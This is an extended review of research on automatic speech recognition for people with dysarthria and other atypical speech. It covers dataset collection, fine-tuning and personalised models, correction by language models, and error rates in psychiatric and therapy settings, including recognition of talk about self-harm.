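The project set out to make recordings available to companies without giving up control over their use. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft support it. It recruits by medical condition, since few people know whether their speech is "spastic" or "ataxic". It began with Parkinson's disease in April 2023 and added ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome and stroke that November, with a target of 400 people per condition.

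A speech therapist first talks with each volunteer. Of the first 746 people with Parkinson's disease who registered, the therapists accepted 283 and turned away 463 whose speech they judged normal. The therapists also check the internet connection, the background noise and whether the person can handle the task, and they can train a relative to help. This help and the option to record at home make participation easier, but the need for equipment and a good connection may still exclude some people.

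Participants record at their own pace on their own devices. They read or repeat 350–400 phrases, mostly commands for a digital assistant and some sentences from novels. They also answer 50–80 open questions, such as how to make breakfast for four people, in about four sentences each. People with lower reading levels get easier prompts, those who cannot read from a screen get a synthetic voice, and those whose speech makes longer answers uncomfortable get single words.

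Many speakers try to speak more clearly when they know they are talking to a computer, so the therapists ask them to talk as they would to family on the sofa after a long day. A recogniser trained only on people's clearest speech could fail when they are tired or relaxed.

A person experienced with dysarthric speech checks every recording. When participants read sentences aloud, transcribers edit the prompt to match what the participant said, and they write out spontaneous answers word for word. Speech therapists also rate some recordings from each participant on features such as breathiness, slow rate and imprecise consonants.

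Organisations that want the Speech Accessibility Project's data submit a one-page proposal and sign an agreement not to identify participants. The project says approval takes about two to four weeks. If a participant withdraws, the project tells organisations to delete that person's recordings and leave them out of future experiments, but a company could comply and still have a model already trained on them.

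About 2,000 people had contributed recordings to the Speech Accessibility Project by the end of September 2025. The project's *Conduct research through the project* lists about 1,130 of them in the current release and some 65 organisations that use the data. The other contributors' recordings are presumably still being prepared or reserved for tests. The project next plans to recruit adults who stutter and adults who are deaf or hard of hearing.

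### Thirty-three hours from one speaker

The average participant in the Speech Accessibility Project's release contributed a little under an hour of speech. For *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker*, Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues (2026) recorded almost 38 hours from one Czech teenager who speaks only 25–30 words a minute. Since a spinal injury, the teenager has had quadriplegia, severe dysarthria and a permanent opening in the windpipe for breathing. No Czech recordings of comparable speech existed.

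The team began with ordinary reading sessions, which the speaker said brought "powerlessness and a sense of futility". The researchers then devised what they call artificial conversations. GPT-4o mini wrote dialogues between two characters about the speaker's interests, and a synthesiser read them aloud, using a different voice for each character. The speaker repeated each of one character's lines during a pause in the recording, and the other character then replied.

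This also solved most of the transcription problem. Each silence was assigned a specific line, so the software could label the recordings automatically, and a single researcher could run the collection. Someone who understood the speaker still had to transcribe spontaneous conversations and answers to questions by hand.

Artificial conversations yielded 420 words per session, compared with 230 for reading. The totals work out at about 22 words per recorded minute in artificial conversations and 26 in reading, so the gain came from longer recordings, and keeping the speaker interested mattered more than getting through each sentence quickly.

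Recording one person's speech took 137 sessions, or almost a year at the usual rate of three a week. The researchers left out personally identifiable information, which reduced the released dataset to 33 hours. The speaker and their legal guardians consented to the release. A clinic could hardly ask every patient to sit through so many sessions, though fewer may be enough for people with milder impairments.

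### Is scarcity the whole explanation?

Moure and colleagues roughly halved one model's error rate by fine-tuning it on recordings from about 350 people, so a lack of suitable recordings clearly causes much of the gap. However, a collection's length in hours does not show how much a recogniser can learn from it.

Many speakers read the same sentences, so a recogniser can learn the sentences themselves. Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues fine-tuned a recogniser on 151 hours of speech from people with Parkinson's disease and tested it on new speakers. WER was 5.2% on sentences that other people had read in the training data and 23.7% on new text. The recogniser had largely learned which sentences to expect. The repeated sentences were not easier, since a recogniser without this fine-tuning did worse on them than on the new text.

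Nguyen and colleagues found the same problem in a much larger and more varied release. Their fine-tuned recogniser got 2.58% of characters wrong when new speakers said sentences from the training data, and 6.42% when they said new sentences. When speakers from the training data said new sentences, it got 5.02% wrong, so having trained on the sentence helped more than having trained on the speaker. Part of the gap between familiar and new sentences was due to length, because the familiar ones were often short commands, but they still had about 1.7 times fewer errors than new sentences among recordings of similar length. Recording more people reading the same commands would add new voices but little new language, and patients will mostly say unscripted things to a health agent.

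The older collections make progress look better than it is. The usual UASpeech test uses speakers whose voices also appear in the training data. They read three blocks of 255 words, two for training and one for testing, and 155 of the words are the same in every block. The training data also includes the remaining test words, read by speakers without dysarthria, so none of the test words is new to the recogniser. For TORGO, *Exploiting Cross Domain Acoustic-to-articulatory Inverted Features For Disordered Speech Recognition* (2022) reports a 50% overlap in spoken content between training and test data. Leaving the test speaker out of training doesn't remove the test prompts from the training data, because TORGO's speakers all had the same prompts, according to *Training Data Augmentation for Dysarthric Automatic Speech Recognition by Text-to-Dysarthric-Speech Synthesis* (2024).

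These collections can also exaggerate the effect of dysarthria. Schu and colleagues estimated that in both UASpeech and TORGO, the recordings of speakers with dysarthria were noisier than those of the comparison speakers, though quieter voices could explain some of the difference. They then trained seven programs to detect dysarthria using only the parts of the recordings without speech. Two programs classified every UASpeech speaker correctly, and four others classified more than 84% correctly. Most of the programs had apparently learned to recognise the recording conditions, although some faint speech may have remained in those parts. A recogniser's extra errors on speakers with dysarthria may therefore be partly due to background noise.

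Some errors are unrelated to training data, so more recordings would not have prevented them. For example, Microsoft's default setting cut off aphasic speech at long silences.

Results for severe impairment are the hardest to interpret. The recogniser that Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned still got about 31% of characters wrong on new sentences from the speakers whom Whisper recognised worst, compared with 2% for those it recognised best. This could be because the sound of severely impaired speech contains too little information, but speakers with severe impairment also have the fewest recordings.

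The Czech project helps separate these explanations, because its recogniser trained on 27 hours of the speaker's own voice. It still got 57% of characters wrong on short, isolated clips. Four assistants who knew the speaker got 71% wrong on average on the same clips, and the best of them, who had helped prepare the dataset, got 42% wrong. The recogniser was a small version of Whisper, so a larger one might come closer to the best listener. But the assistants' results suggest that the sound alone often did not identify the word. In daily life, family and experienced carers can also watch the speaker's lips, follow the conversation and ask the speaker to repeat words. For speech this severely impaired, giving a recogniser video or the earlier conversation may help more than adding hours of audio.

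## How far can new data and personal models close the gap?

Fine-tuning a recogniser on recordings from hundreds of people with atypical speech roughly halves its errors on new speakers. A few hours of one person's speech can reduce errors for that person much more. Synthetic speech and correction by a language model have added less in the tests that measured them separately. Error rates for the most severely atypical speech remain high even with all these methods. A first-time caller to a health service can benefit only from other people's recordings.

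### Training on many speakers

In pooled fine-tuning, developers train an existing recogniser further on recordings of many people with atypical speech. The recogniser can learn, for example, that a weak hiss sometimes stands for a "t", or that a gap can fall inside a word. New users do not have to record their own speech.

The Speech Accessibility Project tested this approach in a 2025 competition with over 400 hours of speech from more than 500 people. Zheng and colleagues report that teams received 290 hours from 369 speakers for training, and that the tests used different speakers and excluded every sentence in the training data. The scoring was more lenient because it compared each transcript with two references, one with disfluencies and one without, kept the lower of the two error rates, and capped the WER of any recording at 100%.

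The baseline, Whisper large-v2 without fine-tuning, had a word error rate of 17.82% on the final test. Twelve of the 22 teams beat it. The winning team, from Toyohashi University of Technology, reached 8.11%, and the next four teams scored between 10.03% and 11.62%.

Ten teams had the training data but did no better than the baseline, so having the recordings is not enough. *Exploring Generative Error Correction for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (La Quatra, Koudounas and colleagues, 2025), one team's paper, reports that fine-tuning Whisper large-v3 made it repeat phrases and leave sentences unfinished. That team switched to large-v2, but three other teams fine-tuned large-v3 successfully.

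The winning method was fairly simple, and the team's leader told the Speech Accessibility Project (2025) that they had "only tested a simple approach". In *Fine-tuning Parakeet-TDT for Dysarthric Speech Recognition in the Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, Takahashi, Hojo and colleagues (2025) explain that they expected the best results from a model that was already very accurate on ordinary speech. They chose Parakeet, an NVIDIA transducer that also predicts how long each word fragment lasts. They cut long recordings into sentences, altered some recordings to create extra training examples, and averaged several versions of the model saved during training into one.

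Gohider and Basir (2025), in *Towards Inclusive and Fair ASR*, also fine-tuned Parakeet and reached 11.8% on the final test. It did only slightly better than ContextNet, a recogniser of a different design. How a team prepares the data and trains the model may therefore matter as much as which model it starts from.

Part of the improvement over the baseline needed no training. The organisers measured an error rate of 22.81% for Whisper large-v3 on the final test, but La Quatra and colleagues got 14.49% from the same model without fine-tuning. Their software split long recordings at pauses before transcribing them, which probably explains much of the difference. The winning system made 44% fewer errors relative to their result, rather than the 54% fewer it made relative to the official baseline.

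Zheng and colleagues reported separate results only for Parkinson's disease and ALS, because the final test had too few speakers with other conditions. The average WER of the top five systems was 10.1% for Parkinson's disease, down from 17.1%, and 7.4% for ALS, down from 16.9%. WER fell less for people with Parkinson's disease even though they supplied most of the training speech, possibly because they differed more from one another. The winning system's WER averaged 9.6% across speakers with Parkinson's disease, with a standard deviation of 14 points, so it must have been far higher for some of them.

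### Scoring the meaning

The competition also ranked teams by a semantic score, which estimates how well a transcript preserves the speaker's meaning:

SemScore = 0.40 × entailment + 0.28 × similarity + 0.32 × sound

The entailment part uses a language model to check whether the transcript keeps the logical content of the reference. The similarity part compares the meanings of the words in context, and the sound part compares the approximate pronunciation of the two texts. The organisers chose the weights that best matched six people's ratings of how well they could understand the speaker's meaning from a set of transcripts.

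Zheng and colleagues use two transcripts of "how do you spell exercise" to show why WER can mislead. One recogniser produced "how do you feel exercise", which has a WER of 20% and a semantic score of 42%. Another produced "how to spell exercise", which has a WER of 40% but a semantic score of 90%.

Systems ranked almost the same on WER and the semantic score. The winning team came first on both, with a semantic score of 88.44% against 75.85% for the baseline. WER is therefore a reasonable way to choose between systems, though it is a poor guide to how badly a single sentence is damaged. The semantic score also has a weakness for clinical use. "Fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike and have related meanings, so confusing them would probably only slightly lower the two components that make up 60% of the score.

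### The second challenge and live transcription

The 2026 challenge has more varied speakers and a second track for live transcription. The Speech Accessibility Project (2026) announced in August that the challenge would be part of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The challenge's main measure is now character error rate (CER), which the organisers say agrees better with human judgements.

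The Speech Accessibility Project's live track measures both the delay from the start of speech to the first text and the delay from the end of the recording to the final text. Teams whose systems offer the best accuracy for their speed share a $10,000 prize.

Nguyen and colleagues, from the company Eloky, fine-tuned the same Parakeet model as the 2025 winners, but on about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 speakers. On the first hidden test, their best entry had a CER of 7.81% and a WER of 11.69%, compared with 15.26% and 21.53% for the official baseline. This WER is higher than the 2025 winners', but the new test has far fewer people with Parkinson's disease, whose speech is often easier to recognise. When Nguyen and colleagues published their results in November, the organisers had not yet released the final test scores.

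Their live entries had a CER of about 8%, almost as low as that of the offline entries, and ran on ordinary processors without a graphics card. In the later entries, the first stable word typically appeared after about 0.4 seconds, and the final text about half a second after the recording ended. Live use therefore need not reduce accuracy much. However, the test recordings have a definite end, whereas a voice agent must also decide whether a silent patient has finished speaking.

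Nguyen and colleagues also tested their system on 41 new speakers and give results by condition:

| Condition | Speakers | CER before fine-tuning | CER after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 11 | 7.5% | 4.8% |
| ALS | 10 | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| Down syndrome | 7 | 14.7% | 7.0% |
| Cerebral palsy | 9 | 20.4% | 8.5% |
| Stroke | 4 | 20.6% | 8.6% |

The conditions with the highest error rates improved most. But the groups are very small, and the plausible range for the stroke group's error rate after fine-tuning is 3% to 17%. The system's character error rate was also about 1.3 times as high on the hidden test as on these 41 people.

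A larger analysis of a single fine-tuned model grouped speakers by how many errors Whisper made on them. These results include only sentences that were not in the training data:

| Whisper's CER for the speaker | Speakers | CER before fine-tuning | CER after | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5–15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 15–30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
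| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

Pooled training helped the hardest-to-recognise speakers most, but the system still got nearly one in three of their characters wrong. Their character error rate was 22 times that of the easiest group before fine-tuning and 16 times afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues also found that several changes that did not affect the overall average made results worse for slow or severely affected speakers. A developer who checks only the average could release such a change without noticing the harm.

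### One person's own recordings

A personalised model learns how one particular speaker pronounces things. Raja, Ganesan and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*, compared this with pooled training on the eight TORGO speakers with dysarthria. They kept the test sentences out of the training data for every speaker, which many earlier TORGO studies had not done. These are the average WERs for two sizes of Whisper when they trained only the encoder:

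| Training | Whisper small | Whisper medium |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 61.4% |
| Other speakers with dysarthria | 49.3% | 45.5% |
| The speaker's own recordings | 36.5% | 31.1% |
| Other speakers first, then the speaker's own (best model) | 32.6% | 28.4% |

A speaker's own recordings helped more than everyone else's combined, even though the whole dataset contained only 132 minutes of speech, or about 15 minutes per person.

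The study's main result is that the small model's average WER fell from 71% to 32% when pooled training came before personal training. The 32% figure is too optimistic because Raja and colleagues built seven versions of the combined model for each speaker and counted only the best one, apparently choosing it by its test results. A real user could not choose that way. The average WER over all seven versions was 36.53%, practically the same as the 36.54% from personal training alone.

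Pooled training may still reduce the number of recordings a person has to make. Combining pooled and personal training gave a WER of 36.43% with 128 recordings from the speaker, compared with 36.99% for personal training alone with up to 256. Halving the number of recordings would matter to someone who tires quickly, but the evidence comes from only eight people.

The benefit also varied between speakers. Personalised models cut WER from 149% to 59% for the man whom Whisper small recognised worst, but only from 7.1% to 6.6% for a man with nearly normal speech. Pooled training made the second man's results slightly worse. Someone with mild dysarthria may therefore gain little from the effort of recording their speech.

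It is unclear which part of a recogniser developers should train, and the answer probably depends on the model and the amount of data. Raja and colleagues got a word error rate of 54% when they trained only the decoder on the speaker's recordings, much worse than when they trained the encoder. But Moure and colleagues halved the errors of a much larger model by training only its language-model part.

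### How many hours does a personalised model need?

*Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (Huber, Kernahan and Waibel, 2026) reports on one German speaker whose dysarthria comes from a viral brain disease. The speaker read 92 hours of text, mostly fairy tales, at home and without supervision. The researchers fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on this speech and put the fine-tuned model into a phone app. The speaker used the app in daily life and could correct its transcripts, which produced another 8.8 hours of recordings.

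| Training speech | WER on read text | WER on everyday recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128.4% | 109.7% |
| 1.4 hours | 15.8% | 38.0% |
| 22.5 hours | 10.7% | 16.1% |
| All the read training speech (89.8 hours) | Not stated | 7.8% |
| All the read training speech and the corrections (98.6 hours) | 9.7% | Not a fair test |

Training on the first 1.4 hours of read speech removed most of the errors on read text, but the model still got more than a third of the words in everyday recordings wrong. A test on read sentences can therefore make a personalised model look ready long before it works in conversation. Recognition of everyday speech kept improving with more data, even though the extra recordings were also read aloud.

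The everyday error rates may be slightly too low. The speaker made the reference transcripts by correcting the app's own output, so any mistake the speaker overlooked would count as correct. The improvement is still far too large for overlooked mistakes to explain. The speaker also reported feeling more confident about speaking because the app was there as a fallback.

A person can also build their own recogniser without a research team. Paulo Condado, a computer scientist with cerebral palsy and dysarthria, recorded 765 sentences (3 hours 22 minutes) in European Portuguese. He and Lobo used the recordings to fine-tune Whisper large-v3 on a desktop computer, and WER fell from 30.4% to 12.4%. The test was fairly strict for a personal model, because Lobo wrote 100 new sentences without seeing the training sentences and Condado recorded them on a different day.

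They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added numbers. This needs much less computing power, so the recordings never had to leave Condado's own machines. But it may be less accurate. In the German study, models adapted with LoRA made 15% to 39% more errors than models fully fine-tuned on the same recordings.

Condado's phone app repeats what he says in a clear synthetic voice, with an average delay of 1.85 seconds on a local network. He uses it to order coffee and explain research ideas. It works noticeably worse in noisy places, and nobody else has yet tried to build a recogniser by following the published instructions.

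Some errors are inaudible when the app reads its transcript aloud. If it transcribes "I want ice cream" as "I want I scream", a listener hears no difference, but a health agent that received the text would get the wrong words.

Condado and Lobo suggest that a recogniser should be able to learn any speech that a familiar listener can understand. Condado's own results fit this idea, since his family and close colleagues understand him well. The harder case of the Czech teenager also fits, since the teenager's own assistants often could not make out the words from the sound alone.

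For that teenager, Nadrchal and colleagues reduced the character error rate from 94% to 43% on scripted conversations and from 153% to 64% on a spontaneous one. A similar recogniser had an error rate of about 20% when someone without an impairment read the same scripts. The teenager still found the system useful and said it understood "essentially most of the time", though not the names of rockets. A transcript with many errors can still help when the other person knows the topic and can ask questions.

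The Czech project also shows that errors depend on the recording device and the speech detector as well as the recogniser. Without a final round of training on recordings made through the phone the teenager would use, average CER rose from 51% to 66%. It rose from the same 51% to 65% when the researchers replaced their custom speech detector with a standard one, which often could not tell the teenager's weak voice from background sound.

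### Synthetic speech

Developers can also create artificial recordings of atypical speech by altering ordinary speech to imitate an impairment, or by training a synthesiser to read new text in an impaired voice. They already know the words, so nobody has to transcribe the recordings. These methods could supply thousands of hours of speech, but only with the distortions that the software can imitate.

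Nadrchal and colleagues first tried three neural voice converters, but none could reproduce the teenager's speech. They then used simpler signal processing on ordinary Czech recordings, replacing the regular vibration of the voice with noise, slowing the speech to a quarter of its speed and inserting quarter-second silences. Listeners could still tell the result from the teenager's real speech.

Training on this simulated speech before the teenager's own recordings helped a little, lowering average CER from 53.3% to 50.6%. Slowing the recordings without the other changes worked slightly better than the full simulation on scripted conversations and short answers, but much worse on spontaneous speech, where CER was 87% instead of 64%. The researchers suggest that the teenager whispers more in real conversation, and that the noise in the full simulation imitates whispering. This explanation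 is a guess, because the spontaneous test was a single conversation.

Nguyen and colleagues halved the baseline's error rate without synthetic speech, so it is not essential for good results. Synthetic speech may be more useful for languages and conditions with almost no real recordings, but results from one Czech speaker are not enough to establish that.

### Correction by a language model

A recogniser can produce several candidate transcripts for one recording, ranked by probability. When speech is unclear, the correct words are sometimes further down the list. A language model can use the text of the candidates, without the audio, to write a corrected version based on which sentences make sense.

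La Quatra and colleagues generated 20 candidate transcripts for each recording and selected five that differed from one another. They then trained Flan-T5, a language model from Google, to turn the five into one transcript. In one case the top candidate was "My favorite play is the one that's set on Monday." The language model chose the second candidate, which was correct: "My favorite pet is the one that sits on my lap."

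Such successes were not common enough to make much difference on the final test:

| System | WER, development recordings | WER, final test |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3, no fine-tuning | 11.6% | 14.5% |
| The same, with the larger corrector | 7.3% | 13.6% |
| Whisper large-v2, fine-tuned | 7.17% | 13.04% |
| The same, with the smaller corrector | 6.40% | 12.89% |

The corrector probably did better on the development recordings because many of their sentences were in its training data. The organisers had removed such sentences from the final test, where the corrector reduced the fine-tuned recogniser's WER by only 0.15 points.

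Correction can also introduce errors that are hard to notice. Another candidate for the sentence about the pet was "My favorite player is the one that's in Orlando." If the list had not included the correct version, a corrector could reasonably have chosen this one, because it is grammatical and makes sense.

The same could happen with medical information. Suppose a patient with slurred speech says "I stopped my lithium", and the recogniser's candidates are "I stopped my with him" and "I stopped by the gym". A language model would very likely choose the second. The first is garbled and might prompt a question, but the second reads normally, so it gives no reason to ask. A safer design would keep all the candidates and ask the patient to repeat the sentence when the candidates differ on an important word.

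On 130 single-word recordings, the fine-tuned system had a WER of 63.08% both with and without correction. It transcribed "football" as "What law?", "tape" as "Hey" and "Birmingham" as "Lonnie Hill". A patient's one-word answer could therefore appear in the transcript as a question or a person's name.

Speakers with the most severe impairments may benefit least. *Re-Sonance* (2026) describes a system that transcribes dysarthric speech, rewrites the transcript with a language model and reads it aloud in a synthetic voice. Rewriting lowered WER from 21.6% to 13.7% for mild dysarthria and by about six points for moderate dysarthria, but raised it by 0.6 points for severe dysarthria, probably because those transcripts contained too few correct words for the language model to work from.

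### Who is left out?

Personalised models depend on the speaker being able to make recordings. The German speaker needed long breaks and told the researchers that recording anywhere but at home would have been impossible. Having to read prompts aloud also excludes many people with aphasia or dementia, and those who cannot see the text. All the personalised models described here are for people with dysarthria. A model trained on the voice of someone with aphasia might learn their pronunciation, but it could not supply a word they were unable to find.

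Fifteen minutes of speech can improve recognition, as the TORGO results show, but usually not enough. Two of the eight speakers still had a WER of about 60% with a personal model. People with the most severe speech impairments may need to make the most recordings, which may also be hardest for them.

A model trained on last year's recordings may no longer fit the speech of someone with a progressive condition such as ALS. Raja and colleagues cite earlier work by Tomanek and others on this risk but did not test it themselves. Condado recorded all his training sentences within a few weeks, so his results cannot show how long a personalised model stays accurate.

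An app that learns from the user's corrections could keep up with gradual changes in their speech. However, the user has to edit the text, and ALS often weakens the hands as well as the voice. A relative or carer could make the corrections, but the user would lose some privacy. Developers could also ask people to record their voices soon after diagnosis, but those recordings would resemble their current speech less as the disease progressed.

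A first-time caller to a health service has no personalised model and may not have time to create one. The most relevant results are therefore those for new speakers, which were still poor for people whose speech is hardest to recognise. Telephone speech may be even harder to recognise, since the Czech results show how much a change of microphone and noise filtering can matter. Callers also often begin with a name or a one-word answer, which the fine-tuned recognisers handled badly.

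A service can't solve this by giving the caller a model trained on someone with similar speech. When Raja and colleagues tested a model personalised for one woman on a man who also had severe dysarthria, his WER was 107%, compared with 89% with the original recogniser. The same risk arises if two people share a phone and the service loads the wrong profile.

Callers who already have a personalised model could use it to speak for them, as Condado's app does. The service would then receive a clear synthetic voice and would need no recordings of the caller. It would still have to accept synthetic voices and allow for the delay before each of the caller's replies.

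## How accurately is speech recognised in mental-health care?

Recognisers make more errors on the speech of people with schizophrenia than on that of healthy speakers, at least in short spoken tests. The one direct comparison that mostly involved people with depression found no difference. Apparently nobody has reported separate results for mania or severe depression. In recorded therapy sessions, recognisers get about one word in four wrong. Where researchers compared speakers, recognisers made as many errors on therapists' speech as on patients', so the patients' conditions are unlikely to be the main cause of the errors.

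Psychiatric conditions could still affect recognition. Kumar and colleagues mention slow speech in depression, fast speech in mania and invented words in psychosis. Dysarthria can similarly make speech rushed, and aphasia can produce non-words.

### Therapy sessions

Miner, Haque and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the accuracy of automatic speech recognition for psychotherapy*, used Google's speech recognition service to transcribe 100 American college counselling sessions recorded between 2013 and 2016. Each session was with a different patient. The patients were 23 years old on average, and 87% were women. The word error rate (WER) averaged 25% but ranged from 8% to 74% across sessions.

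The average error rate was 25% for patients and 26% for therapists. Since both groups took part in the same conversations, the patients' conditions seem to have made little difference. But these patients were students attending counselling, who may have few symptoms that affect speech. Patients had higher error rates than clinicians in the Indian hospital interviews, where many patients were probably more ill and also sat further from the microphone.

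Miner and colleagues also checked words related to the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. Patients said these words 1,063 times, and the recogniser transcribed 852 of them correctly, a sensitivity of 80%. It also wrote one of these words 178 times when the patient had said something else. The everyday words "bad", "badly" and "poorly" made up 38% of the instances, so they heavily influence these totals. In the group of words that includes "death" and "suicide", the recogniser missed 17 of 103.

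A newer recogniser did no better on German therapy sessions. In *Development and validation of large language model rating scales*, Eberhardt, Vehlen and colleagues (2025) compared manual transcripts of 342 sessions with those from WhisperX, a version of Whisper that adds precise timings, and found a WER of 26.8%. Their scoring was probably harsher, though, because they averaged the rates for individual sentences instead of pooling all the words, which tends to give a higher WER. They also scored patients' and therapists' words separately, so a correct word assigned to the wrong speaker could count as an error.

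The recording set-up probably matters too. In each German session, one microphone recorded both people. Seyedi used video calls that recorded each interviewee on a separate track, and the best automatic service had a median WER of 8.9%. *Using automated syllable counting to detect missing information in speech transcripts* lists distance from the microphone, background noise and the narrow frequency range of telephone lines among the factors that affect clinical transcripts. A patient talking to a health agent usually holds the phone and has no therapist talking in the same room, so the video calls may be the better guide to the audio an agent would receive.

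Error rates are even higher in some everyday settings. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) reports a WER of 45.2% on 92 of the American-style primary-care visits transcribed with WhisperX.

The true rate is probably lower, because the manual transcripts contained placeholders for names and notes about noises, which the recogniser could not match. *Automated Fidelity Monitoring of Lay-Delivered Mental Health Interventions Using Large Language Models* covers sessions in Kenya led by lay people rather than clinicians. A small version of Whisper had a WER of 34% on ten of these sessions, even after fine-tuning.

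Psychiatric vocabulary alone does not seem to cause error rates this high. Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews*, recorded six simulated admission interviews in German on a smartphone, with nurses, doctors and volunteers playing the patients. Whisper's WER averaged 9.4%, and was 9% for the simulated case of schizophrenia. Because the speakers were acting, these rates do not measure how well Whisper recognises real patients.

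The simulated interviews show how a few errors can change a clinical picture. Whisper wrote "Metazapine" for the antidepressant mirtazapine and "hypothermia" for high blood pressure. One "patient" correctly spelled "radio" backwards, a common test of concentration, but the transcript contained only three of the five letters. A clinician reading it would have seen a false sign of poor concentration.

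### Talk about self-harm

Miner and colleagues had clinicians mark every sentence about harm to oneself or others in 20 of the sessions. They found 97 such sentences in ten sessions, 52 from patients and 45 from therapists. WER averaged 34% on these sentences, compared with 25% overall, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

Errors were also spread very unevenly across the sentences about harm. Half of these sentences had a WER of 16% or less, while some were completely wrong. The 25% is an average over whole sessions, in which very good and very bad sentences largely cancel out. A few badly recognised sentences can therefore explain the higher average for talk about harm, so the study is weak evidence that such talk is generally harder to recognise.

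By another measure, the recogniser did better on sentences about harm than on the sessions overall. Miner and colleagues represented words as vectors, with related meanings close together, and measured the distance between each spoken sentence and its transcript. The distance averaged 0.61 for sentences about harm and 1.20 for the sessions overall. For comparison, it averaged 1.14 between sentences and human paraphrases of them, and 2.97 between random sentences.

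A transcript can be unsafe to act on even when its semantic distance from the speech is small. The researchers classed "had died" and "is dying" as similar in meaning, but a therapist would respond to them very differently. A missing "not" would probably change the distance only slightly.

Some errors hid important questions or statements, which a crisis filter could then miss. When a therapist asked about "any plans to hurt yourself", the recogniser transcribed "dirt yourself", and "feeling depressed" became "feeling the preston". Another error could raise a false alarm, because it changed someone's plan to "appeal the schools" into a plan to "kill the schools".

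In *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), two versions of Whisper transcribed synthetic spoken conversations with unsafe content. Both had noticeably higher word error rates on turns about self-harm than on turns in most other categories. The paper attributes the difference to the words themselves, because a synthetic voice does not cry or whisper from distress. Real callers' voices might cause further errors, but these conversations cannot show how many.

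### Depression

Seyedi compared 47 people with a mental-health condition and 18 controls in research interviews that resembled a first psychiatric appointment. The interviews lasted 46 minutes on average. These are the median WERs for three automatic services and one that uses human transcribers:

| Service | Controls | People with a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Rev (human transcribers) | 8.6% | 6.9% |
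| Amazon Transcribe | 9.0% | 8.7% |
| Whisper medium | 16.1% | 16.1% |
| Zoom live transcription | 18.6% | 19.4% |

None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant. Major depression was the main diagnosis for 35 of the 47, so the result is fairly good evidence against a large gap for outpatients with depression. The sample is too small to rule out a gap of a few points.

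The study provides very little evidence about psychosis or mania because only nine participants had either condition. Even if those nine had the highest error rates in their group, the median would still be the error rate of one of the other 38. Seyedi did not report results for the nine separately, and called for larger studies of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia.

The researchers cut silences longer than one second before sending the audio to Amazon and Whisper. If people with depression paused for longer, this may have hidden errors that the pauses would have caused. But Zoom's service received the audio with its silences and showed no significant gap either.

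Depression probably doesn't slow most people's speech enough to affect recognition much. In *Optimizing Speech-Input Length for Speaker-Independent Depression Classification* (2025), speakers with depression were only about five words a minute slower than the others, against an overall average of 143. The slowing increased with severity but remained small.

*Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and Luz, 2026) reports a word error rate of 9.2% for Whisper large-v3 on short recordings of 111 people in Scotland, 34 of whom had a history of depression. The low average is reassuring, but the rate could still be moderately higher for those 34, since 12% for them and 8% for everyone else would give almost the same average. Some of the 34 may also have recovered long before the recording.

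### Schizophrenia and disorganised speech

For the 2020 paper *Applying speech technologies to assess verbal memory*, researchers asked patients with serious mental illness and healthy participants to retell stories. Google's recogniser had a word error rate of 43.7% for the patients and 17.1% for the healthy participants, according to a passage quoted in Language Log's *Using automatic speech-to-text in clinical applications*. The post notes that scores on such memory tests also vary with social, cultural and economic factors. Differences in dialect or education could similarly explain part of the gap in error rates.

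The clearest recent comparison is in Slovene. Rajher, Marinković and colleagues (2025), in *Automated speech-fluency explanations for schizophrenia diagnosis*, tested 58 people with schizophrenia and 68 healthy people of similar age and gender. Participants had one minute to name words beginning with "L" and another to name animals. The manual transcripts contained only the answers, so the researchers had GPT-4o remove comments and fillers from the automatic ones and correct obvious mistakes. The remaining error rates were:

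| Recogniser | Healthy speakers | People with schizophrenia |
|---|---|---|
| Truebar | 25% | 48% |
| Soniox | 33% | 55% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 40% | 68% |

All three recognisers did much worse on the patients' speech, and the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Invented words can explain little of it, because they made up only 2.5% of the patients' answers in the letter task and 0.4% in the animal task.

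Part of the gap may arise because the patients said less. In the animal task, they produced about 11 phrases a minute, compared with about 22 for healthy speakers. If a recogniser adds two false words to each recording, WER rises by about 18 points for someone who gives 11 one-word answers and by about 9 points for someone who gives 22. The patients' longest silence also took up 44% of the task on average, compared with 20% for healthy speakers, so there was more silence where the recogniser could add false words.

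The two groups also took the test in different places, the patients at a psychiatric clinic and the healthy speakers at a computer science faculty, all with built-in laptop microphones. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) warns that research on detecting depression from speech has paid too little attention to recording conditions, which are also a concern here. A list of unrelated words also gives the decoder less context than conversation does. The 23-point gap for Truebar is therefore a poor estimate of the gap a health agent would face.

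Differences among people with psychosis are easier to interpret, because researchers can compare patients who did the same task. *Reading Between the Lines* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used audio diaries that people who hear voices recorded on their phones. Two raters scored each diary for derailment, which means slipping from one idea to another without a clear connection. WhisperX had a WER of 14.5%, and the base Whisper model had 21.3%.

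Error rates rose with derailment, but the correlation was weak (0.24), so derailment accounts for only about 6% of the variation in how the diaries ranked on WER. Sudden topic changes may cause more errors because the earlier words no longer help the decoder predict the next ones. But the more disorganised diaries were also longer and contained more pauses, and the researchers did not separate these effects.

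The 14.5% average may be slightly too low, because Chen and colleagues left out seven of 310 diaries whose automatic transcripts made no sense at all. Counting those as completely wrong raises the average to about 16%. The study shows that disorganised speech is harder to recognise, but it had no healthy comparison group, so it can't show how much recognition accuracy differs between people who hear voices and everyone else.

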